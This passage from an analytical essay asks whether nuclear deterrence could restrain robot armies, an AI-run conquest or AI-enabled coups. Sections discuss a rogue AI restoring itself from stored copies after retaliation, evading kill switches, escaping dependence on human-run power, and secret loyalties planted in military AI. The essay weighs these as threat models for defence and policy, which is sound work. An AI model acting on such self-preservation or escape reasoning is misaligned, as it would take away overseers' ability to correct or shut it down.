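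Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Because each company spreads its chips over many places, this figure is a better guide to how few organisations an AI-dependent government relies on than to how much a war would destroy.

Chips are harder to replace than buildings. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, but one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). Broader definitions of "advanced" give a lower share. Evertiq, an electronics news site, puts Taiwan's share of advanced manufacturing capacity at 68 percent in 2023 and reports a forecast of 60 percent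 for 2027.

Retaliation against the United States or China would leave Taiwan's chip factories standing. But the attacker would need new chips from a supplier that might refuse to sell to a country that had just started a nuclear war. Because chip production is now concentrated in Taiwan, the attacker's losses would be slow to replace as well as expensive.

This reply is strongest today and could weaken. The economy Shulman describes could make its own chips, and a ruler who planned a conquest years ahead could spread factories widely or put them underground. That would cost money, though, and other countries might notice.

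### Losing 99 percent and recovering

A comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that retaliation would not deter an AI, because it could restore copies of itself from backups after a war. The AI might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy were completely destroyed, since the remaining 1 percent could then rebuild without opposition.

An AI could plausibly survive retaliation by keeping many stored copies of itself. If it had 50 copies and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed, there would be about a 92 percent chance that at least one survived. But a stored copy can't do anything until someone or something runs it on working chips with a power supply.

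Recovery could also be quick in an economy of self-building machines. An industry reduced to 1 percent of its size would have to double a little under seven times to recover. That would take more than three years if each doubling took six months, and less than seven months at the extreme rate of twelve doublings a year. An AI that cared only about the next thousand years might see the loss of 99 percent of its industry as a delay, though a government today would regard it as the end of the country.

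The weak part of the argument is the phrase "without opposition". Suppose a third country had an industry as large as the attacker's before the war and took no part in the fighting. Afterwards, its industry would be a hundred times larger than the attacker's. If both industries then doubled at the same rate, that ratio would hold, and the third country could dictate terms to the attacker or destroy it. Fast growth makes the damage easier to repair, but it also makes falling behind disastrous. An attacker would therefore have to worry about every country that might still be intact after the war, including those without nuclear weapons.

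That protection depends on how far ahead the attacker is. If its industry were already a thousand times as large as everyone else's combined, the surviving 1 percent would still be ten times as large. An attacker that far ahead would have little motive to invade anyone, for the reasons Shulman gives, but third parties could not restrain it.

Destroying an enemy completely is also harder than the comment assumes. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how a small team he led tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The team considered engineered pathogens and powerful greenhouse gases more plausible routes to extinction, though immensely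 difficult ones. An AI that wanted to conquer one country would not need to kill everyone on Earth, but one that counted on rebuilding unopposed would have to deal with many hostile survivors.

### An AI that belongs to no country

A defender can threaten a state's territory, leaders and people, but an AI acting for no state has none of these. It may run on rented or stolen computers in twenty countries, so a nuclear strike against it would kill people whose governments had done nothing, and those governments might retaliate. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about "artificial superintelligence", holds that powerful nations can deter each other but that nonstate actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence". An AI without a state would be a nonstate actor that is unusually hard to locate. It would also be hard to identify, and attribution was a key concern for participants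 in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The defender would also have to guess what the AI wanted. Whatever its goal, the AI would probably need to avoid being shut down to achieve it. *Lessons from the Cold War* asks whether people could turn this need into a deterrent by making sure that advanced AI cannot survive without them. Today's systems depend on data centres and power grids that people built and run, so they would defeat their own goals by killing off humanity.

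That form of deterrence needs no nuclear weapons, and it might work better than they would. Vermeer's team also found that an AI trying to cause human extinction would need to be able to operate without human support. But an AI with a robot army that could take and hold territory might already have machines that could maintain its power stations, so it could depend much less on people by the time it could attempt a conquest.

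If deterrence failed, a government might try to disable the AI directly. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three emergency measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity or the US government. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could shut down power plants, mobile phone towers and electronic devices, and explosions higher up could damage or destroy satellites (CSIS, *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*).

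In Vermeer's analysis, this would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulse would have to damage enough of the equipment the AI relied on. Nobody can know this without trying it, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength about tenfold.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons. If each explosion strongly affected 100,000 square kilometres, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.
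- The pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover while hospitals, telephones and power grids were still down.
- Other nuclear-armed states would have to refrain from retaliating, although the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly if the effect had to be global, and concludes that the method may not be viable. If the AI depends on a known group of data centres, cutting off their electricity would do far less damage.

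The other two measures look little better. Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and military communications, and would probably fail because the network has very few central points that one government could switch off. Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one is speculative, and people might lose control of the specialised AI too. Companies are also building switches to turn off dangerous systems, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether these would stop an AI designed to evade them. Vermeer mainly recommends planning with other countries beforehand and, above all, preventing such an AI from emerging.

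Vermeer set aside whether anyone could deter a rogue AI, but the analysis suggests that a threat to set off high-altitude nuclear explosions would be hard to believe. Carrying it out would cripple the country that made the threat, might not cripple the AI, and could start a nuclear war with another country. An AI capable of endangering a government could presumably recognize this.

### Nuclear weapons on the defender's own land

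A defender could avoid many of these problems by using nuclear weapons against the invading machines on its own side of the border, as in the example of the emptied district. Such strikes would work the same way whether a state, an indifferent ruler or an AI had sent the machines. An attacker that had lost only machines might also be less likely to respond with nuclear weapons, which would make the defender's threat easier to believe.

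During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons against an invasion of its own territory. It expected to be outnumbered in West Germany, so the United States kept thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, including nuclear mines meant to block roads and mountain passes. In a 1955 exercise called Carte Blanche, NATO air forces simulated more than 300 nuclear explosions, most of them on German soil, which would have killed an estimated 1.7 million Germans. Many West Germans objected to a defense that would have destroyed much of their country.

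Pakistan's Nasr missile creates the same dilemma, because its range is so short that Pakistan might well have to fire it at Indian troops on Pakistani territory. India might still retaliate, because its declared policy treats a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere as grounds for a nuclear response. A country with a robot army could announce the same rule for its robots, but a threat to start a nuclear war over equipment would be less credible.

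Machines would also be a worse target for nuclear weapons than the armies those weapons were designed for. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States developed the neutron bomb, designed to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less damage to nearby towns. A robot has no crew to kill, and although radiation can damage its electronics, designers can partly protect them.

The invader could also field more robots than the defender's nuclear weapons could disable. If 20,000 robots were spread across a province and each weapon disabled 100 of them, the defender would need 200 weapons to disable them all, more than the 170 in Pakistan's stockpile. If the robots cost $30,000 each, every weapon would disable only $3 million worth of equipment.

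The threat of nuclear attack could still slow an invasion. Soviet forces in the Cold War had to plan to spread out in case NATO used nuclear weapons, and a dispersed army has more trouble breaking through a defended line. But drones in Ukraine already force armies to disperse, so nuclear weapons might add little beyond the fear of a later strike on the invader's territory. That fear matters only if the invader values what is there.

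### Nuclear winter

A large nuclear war could harm the attacker even if its defences stopped every missile. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, temperatures would start to fall within weeks and reach their lowest point two to three years after the war, with effects in both hemispheres.

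The main danger is famine. *Extinction of the human species*, another review, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Damage to the ozone layer would cause further deaths by letting in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, though this is far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine.

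In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that this made a nuclear first strike irrational, since the attacker's own population could starve even if nobody fired back. Scientists now call the idea "self-assured destruction". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a long disagreement about how severe the cooling would be. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect it to be devastating, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable first strike has influenced their judgement, which may be true but doesn't establish how much soot a burning city would produce.

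Most of the dispute is about how much of that soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Both groups accept that enough of it would cool the planet sharply, but Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects than Xia's team assumes. The US Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties at every step, from how many weapons a war would involve to how modern buildings burn and how societies would cope. These uncertainties add up, and the committee gave no estimate of its own for how bad the outcome would be. Its remit also excluded radioactive fallout. The committee noted that some earlier studies assumed states would use their entire arsenals, when about half is more likely. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

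Even a disputed risk of nuclear winter can affect an attacker's decision. Suppose a ruler places a value of only 6 on everything that retaliation would directly destroy. The expected loss from a large invasion is then about 4.4, and the invasion looks worthwhile. If the ruler also sees a 20 percent chance that retaliation would cause a nuclear winter, with a further loss of 30, L rises from 6 to 12 and the expected loss to about 8.7, which is enough to deter the attack. A ruler who believed the weapons laboratories might put that chance near zero and invade.

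Robots do not need food, so an AI or a ruler with a large store of food might care much less about failed harvests than a government with hungry voters would. But a loss of sunlight could still hurt them by reducing solar power. In the worst cases the National Academies describe, the light available to ocean plants falls by up to half, and solar panels would presumably lose a similar share of their output. An attacker that had invaded a desert for its sunlight could find the land much less useful for several years, unless it had nuclear reactors or power from space.

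Nuclear winter may also make the defender less willing to retaliate, because the famine would reach its own survivors and countries outside the war. A single warning shot would carry almost no such risk, so it would be easier to order, but the attacker would have less to fear from it.

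## People the threat does not protect

In nearly all the examples so far, the defender has its own nuclear weapons. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have none, and a little over half of the world's people live in those countries. Some of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally that has promised to protect them. The rest would need another way to stop an autonomous army.

### How many people the threat covers

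The table uses rounded United Nations population projections for 2026, and land areas without lakes and rivers.

| State or group | People (millions) | Land (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 2.97 |
| China | 1,413 | 9.39 |
| United States | 349 | 9.15 |
| Pakistan | 259 | 0.77 |
| Russia | 143 | 16.38 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 0.24 |
| France | 67 | 0.55 |
| North Korea | 27 | 0.12 |
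| Israel | 10 | 0.02 |
| **Nine nuclear-armed states** | **3,815** | **39.6** |
| The other 29 NATO members | 505 | 13.6 |
| Japan, South Korea and Australia | 201 | 8.2 |
| Belarus, under Russian protection | 9 | 0.2 |
| **With allies** | **4,530** | **61.6** |

The world has about 8.3 billion people and 130 million square kilometres of land, excluding Antarctica and Greenland. The nine nuclear-armed states have 3.815 billion of these people (46 percent) and 39.6 million square kilometres of this land (30 percent). With their allies, the totals rise to 4.53 billion people (55 percent) and 61.6 million square kilometres (47 percent).

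The list of allies is partly a matter of judgement. It leaves out the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, because analysts do not usually count it as under US nuclear protection. It also leaves out Saudi Arabia, which signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, because the two governments have not made clear whether the pact covers nuclear weapons.

Most of the other 3.8 billion people live in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and southern Asia. Their land includes the Sahara and the two countries that mine the most copper, Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An attacker that wanted sunlight and metals for an automated economy could find plenty of both without invading a nuclear-armed state or its ally.

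Even 55 percent is generous, because it includes 2,890 million people in India and China, whose governments have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If an attacker took those promises literally, the threat would protect at most 1,640 million people, or 20 percent of the world, from conventional conquest. Only 925 million of them, or 11 percent of the world, live in a state that would be retaliating for an attack on itself.

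### Retaliating for someone else

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally. This promise is harder to believe than a promise to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because a president who retaliates for an ally still has a whole country to lose, while one whose own country is being overrun has little left to protect by holding back. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and de Gaulle's doubts helped to justify France's own nuclear weapons.

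A doubtful promise to retaliate can still deter a large invasion. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the attacker does not invade if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 6 percent. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, came to nearly the same figure by intuition. He thought a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took a 95 percent chance to reassure the Europeans.

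The promise is weakest for small seizures. Chyba describes long-standing worries about Narva, an Estonian border city where 88 percent of residents are ethnic Russians. In June 2022 Vladimir Putin said that Peter the Great had only "returned" such places to Russia in the early 1700s. If an attacker sees a 2 percent chance that a country would use nuclear weapons over its own borderland, it would presumably see a smaller chance that Washington would use them over Narva.

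Two weeks after Putin's remark, Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that NATO planned to lose her country and liberate it about six months later. She cited Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as evidence that a tripwire was not enough. In 2023 NATO adopted a policy of forward defence, which means trying to hold allied territory from the start. A robot army would strengthen Kallas's objection, because an invader that meant to empty Estonia could drive out many of its 1.3 million people long before anyone came to liberate them.

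### How the United States has tried to make its promise believable

Nuclear sharing is the oldest remedy apart from stationing troops. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries for allied aircraft to drop in a war. Both governments have to approve their use, according to Hindustan Times' *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. Sharing gives an ally a veto and a visible role, but it cannot make a reluctant American president approve a strike.

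American officials have also tried to give the president more choices between doing nothing and starting an all-out nuclear war. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described this effort in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026). He said that the United States needs a credible extended deterrent, and that nuclear strategy has to match the American interests at stake and the risks worth running for them. That is sensible, but it implies that allies whose land matters less to Washington should expect it to run less risk for them.

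Bahk (2026) reports in *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula* that the Pentagon wants tactical nuclear weapons to play a larger part in defending allies against China or Russia. Like France's single warning shot, a threat to use these weapons is easier to believe but less frightening, and the weapon might explode on the ally's territory.

Consultation is the other main remedy. In December 2024 Japan and the United States agreed on their first guidelines for extended deterrence, which let Japan give its views on American nuclear use at every stage of a crisis. The US president still decides alone (The Japan News' *Japan, U.S. to communicate on possible use of N-weapons* (2024)). South Korea and the United States have a Nuclear Consultative Group, which met in Seoul on 11 June 2026 to discuss stronger deterrence against North Korea (AsiaOne's *US, South Korea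 hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026)).

A president can undo such work quickly. In 2024 the United States and South Korea agreed that South Korea would take part in American nuclear operations through exercises and training. On 16 August 2026 President Trump ordered cuts to joint exercises and called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful". In *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, Sohn and Lee (2026) argue that South Korea needs a larger role. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, prefers nuclear cruise missiles on American submarines to NATO-style sharing. Sohn and Lee criticise his plan because it would leave both the weapon and its delivery entirely under American control.

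A nuclear guarantee does not protect an ally from the country that provides it. In January 2025 Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. If the United States is the first country to build a large robot army, its allies will depend for their main nuclear protection on the country most able to conquer them.

### The French and British offer

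European governments have started looking for a second guarantor. In the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), Britain and France agreed that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. The British government later told Parliament that an adversary threatening either country's vital interests could face the nuclear forces of both. Neither statement promises a nuclear strike, and PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the declaration does not make nuclear use automatic.

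In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron went further and announced "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear-armed aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries. France will also build more warheads (Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026)). According to Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow*, ten countries have joined, and British fighters escorted French aircraft in a simulated nuclear strike for the first time on 20 and 21 October.

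The French Ministry for the Armed Forces says the offer includes no sharing of the decision to use nuclear weapons and no security guarantee in the strict sense. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the members most exposed to Russia, are not among the ten participants. The ministry says France's vital interests in Europe extend beyond the participants, so Russia could not safely assume that they exclude the Baltic states. But the president elected in April 2027 could interpret those interests differently.

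This kind of vagueness may be enough to deter a large invasion. If an attacker sees a 4 percent chance of American retaliation and an independent 3 percent chance of French retaliation, the chance that at least one country retaliates is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or 6.9 percent. That is just above the 6 percent needed in the example, if France could do as much harm as the United States. But the two chances are probably not independent, since France might be more willing to retaliate if the United States already had.

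Poland has sought more protection from its allies' nuclear weapons without asking for its own. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should explore options related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Poland has since joined the French programme, which Tusk welcomed as a way to ensure that enemies "will never dare to attack us" (Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*). In April 2026 Tusk said that Poland was not seeking to have nuclear weapons on its soil (Ta Nea's *Politico*, 2026, a Greek account of a Politico report).

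### South Korea and Japan

At a press conference in June 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, ruled out a South Korean nuclear bomb. He expects that Japan and Taiwan would follow, and thinks that a country so dependent on exports could not survive the sanctions (Info.sk's *I Če-mjong*, in Slovak). The floor leader of the main opposition party said in September that the party wants stronger nuclear deterrence (The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence* (2026)).

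Japan's three non-nuclear principles are that it will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. In December 2025 the government rejected a security official's suggestion that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons (Lokmat Times). The following July the defence minister called for a discussion of nuclear deterrence "without setting any taboos", and the government replied that it still held to the principles (Jiji Press, *Japan Says It Remains Committed to Nonnuclear Principles*). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi repeated the commitment in August (*Address by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the Nagasaki Peace Memorial Ceremony*, 2026).

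The third principle may soon have an exception. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* reports that in November 2026 the government was considering whether to allow nuclear weapons into the country during an emergency. This would probably mean port calls by American ships, which would give Japan a more visible link to American forces but no control over them.

### Conquest behind a nuclear shield

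A nuclear-armed attacker can also use its arsenal to keep others from helping a country that has no nuclear weapons and no guarantor. Suppose a friendly power values the victim's freedom at 5 and thinks sending its army would have an 80 percent chance of saving it. The expected benefit is 4. If the friendly power counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100, it stays out once it thinks intervening carries more than a 4 percent chance of one. As in the large invasion, a small chance of nuclear war is enough to deter, but here the deterrence protects the invader.

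Goldstein and Salib describe a convention against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, in which nuclear powers fight each other through smaller states. The side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. They conclude that a country with AGI might start many more of these wars while barely raising the risk of nuclear war, as long as it left nuclear-armed states alone.

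Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest recent case of a nuclear arsenal shielding an invader. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. The memorandum obliged nobody to defend Ukraine, and its only remedy was an appeal to the UN Security Council, where all three of those countries have a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and tried to take the whole country in 2022.

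Chyba thinks Russia used nuclear threats to keep NATO out of the war and to limit the amount and quality of Western aid and how Ukraine could use it. NATO did stay out. In autumn 2022, according to press reports that Chyba cites, American intelligence thought the chance of Russian nuclear use could rise as high as 50 percent. That assessment probably affected what Washington was willing to send.

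There is also good evidence that the threats achieved less than Russia wanted. The United States tested them by sending a slightly more powerful weapon or relaxing a restriction, watching how Russia reacted, and going further if Russia only complained. Ukraine eventually received Western tanks, F-16 fighters and long-range missiles. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, and Russia replied by issuing a new nuclear doctrine and firing a missile without a nuclear warhead.

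Russia's nuclear deterrent also did not reliably protect the land Russia had taken. On 30 September 2022 Putin declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and promised to defend them by every available means. In those regions, Ukrainian troops entered the town of Lyman the next day and the city of Kherson six weeks later.

NATO might have stayed out even without the nuclear threat, since a conventional war with Russia would have been terrible too. President Biden had ruled out sending troops by December 2021, before the invasion. Chyba says it is hard to separate fear of nuclear weapons from fear of a major war, especially since a major war could become nuclear. Low stocks and the need to train crews also slowed some aid.

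The threats probably did more to delay help than to prevent it. Washington took nearly 33 months from the invasion to allow those long-range strikes. The delay mattered less than it might have because Ukraine survived the first weeks, although Russia had planned to take Kyiv within days. If a robot army could finish a conquest in one month, outsiders would not have time to test the threats so carefully and would have to decide almost at once how much nuclear risk to accept.

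Park extends the stability-instability paradox to wars against countries without nuclear weapons. If each side has a nuclear-armed backer, the two backers deter each other, and intense fighting can continue below the "strategic ceiling" this creates. Israel's bombing of Iran in June 2025 is one of Park's examples, since Russia did not intervene. The mechanism is plausible, but Park studies three conflicts that broke out, so we cannot learn from them how many others nuclear weapons prevented. States without nuclear weapons also invade their neighbours.

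### Whether fear of robot armies would spread nuclear weapons

A government that saw autonomous forces overrun a neighbour might well want nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards and that the first ones contained no computers. A country that could not hope to match a rival's AI could still build a weapon that engineers first built in 1945.

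Building nuclear weapons would take years, and the attempt might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Israel bombed Iran in 2025 because it feared Iran was close to a weapon. Better AI would probably make a secret programme easier to find. Lee's worry about sanctions applies to most trading countries. An ally that built its own weapons might also lose some of the protection it already had. Chyba notes that Washington has worked to stop friends such as Germany, South Korea and Taiwan from getting nuclear weapons, partly because it fears an ally could drag it into a nuclear war.

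A threatened country can also defend itself by denial, using cheap drones, mines and robots to block an invasion. It could have these in place sooner than a nuclear missile, and would probably face fewer sanctions for them. Against an attacker with far better machines, they might only delay the invasion, but the delay would still be useful to a country waiting for help or secretly building a bomb.

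If Japan, South Korea and Poland all built nuclear weapons, their 212 million people would be protected by a more believable threat. The share of the world's people covered by nuclear weapons or guarantees would still be 55 percent, because all three countries already have American protection. Raising it to two-thirds would take weapons or guarantees for about five of the most populous uncovered countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. None of these is known to be seeking nuclear weapons.

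New arsenals would also be small. In the earlier example of a first strike combined with missile defences, each warhead had a 1 percent chance of getting through. Ten warheads would give a 9.6 percent chance that at least one reached the attacker. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss would be 0.096 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or about 7.7, which is still more than the gain of 5. But if the attacker valued the loss of a city at 20 instead of 100, the expected loss would be about 1.5, and the attacker would invade.

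Every additional arsenal also brings some risk of accident or theft. If each nuclear state had an independent one in 1,000 chance a year of causing an unintended explosion, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be 36 percent with nine nuclear states and 63 percent with 20. Spreading nuclear weapons to protect everyone from robots could therefore kill more people than it saved from conquest.

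### Governments that turn machines on their own people

People can also lose their land to their own government. In February 1944 the Soviet government deported nearly 500,000 Chechens and Ingush from the Caucasus. It used about 120,000 soldiers and secret police, or roughly one for every four people removed. A government with enough robots would not need so many people willing to do such work, and it might no longer need the labour or taxes of those it removed.

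Nuclear threats do nothing to stop a government from attacking its own people. If the government has nuclear weapons, it would have to order retaliation against itself, which it won't do. If it has none, another country with nuclear weapons would have to risk killing the people it wanted to protect, over a crime that did not threaten it. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Several nuclear-armed states condemned the campaign, but none threatened a nuclear strike.

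A nuclear arsenal can make such crimes safer to commit. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo. Later that year Russia began a second war in Chechnya, which displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and no outside power intervened. Russia's size and legal claim to Chechnya were also reasons to stay out, but its nuclear arsenal ruled out bombing Moscow as NATO had bombed Belgrade. The 3.8 billion people who live in nuclear-armed states therefore have the best protection against foreign robots, but very little hope that another country would use force to rescue them from their own government's robots.

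### Coups with automated forces

The government might itself have come to power in a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Plotters with robots would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse orders. During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

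The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist that military AI be loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. A few people at a leading AI company or in a government could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

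Nuclear weapons would not protect a country from a coup carried out with its own military robots. The plotters would live in the same cities as everyone else, so a nuclear strike on them would also destroy much of what they had seized. If the coup succeeded, its leaders would probably inherit the launch codes and could use the threat of nuclear attack to deter foreign intervention. Davidson and colleagues recommend preventive measures, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable models. A military could also buy its robots' software from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's software would not affect every robot.

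### Losing land through the market

Displacement could also happen gradually and legally. Suppose a landlord earns $500 a year from renting a hectare to a farmer, and a company that runs solar farms with robots could earn $5,000 a year from the same land. The company could pay the landlord several times the old rent and still make a profit, but the farmer would have to leave. If this happens across a region, most of its people may have to move away without anyone having threatened them.

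*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might not prevent this. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests, even if no AI is trying to seize power. Influence in one area can then weaken protection in another. For example, companies that earn most of a country's income could pay for the campaigns and lobbying that shape its land laws.

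A nuclear threat is meant to deter an attack, but here the land would change hands through thousands of ordinary contracts. The defence ministry might know exactly who had bought it and still have no attacker to retaliate against, because the sellers agreed and the government collected tax on the sales. If foreign investors owned the solar farms, it would be absurd to launch a nuclear strike on their home country because they had bought land.

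Economic pressure from another state comes closer to coercion. A country with an automated economy could refuse to sell medicine or chips to a poorer neighbour until it leased out half its territory. The neighbour could reject the demand, but its people would suffer, and even a nuclear-armed government could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over a trade embargo.

Laws could do more than nuclear weapons in these cases. A government could limit foreign ownership, protect tenants, and share taxes on automated industry with the people who lost their land. It would have to do this while voters and workers still had enough influence to make it act. The longer it waited, the more of its revenue would come from the machines' owners rather than the people being displaced.
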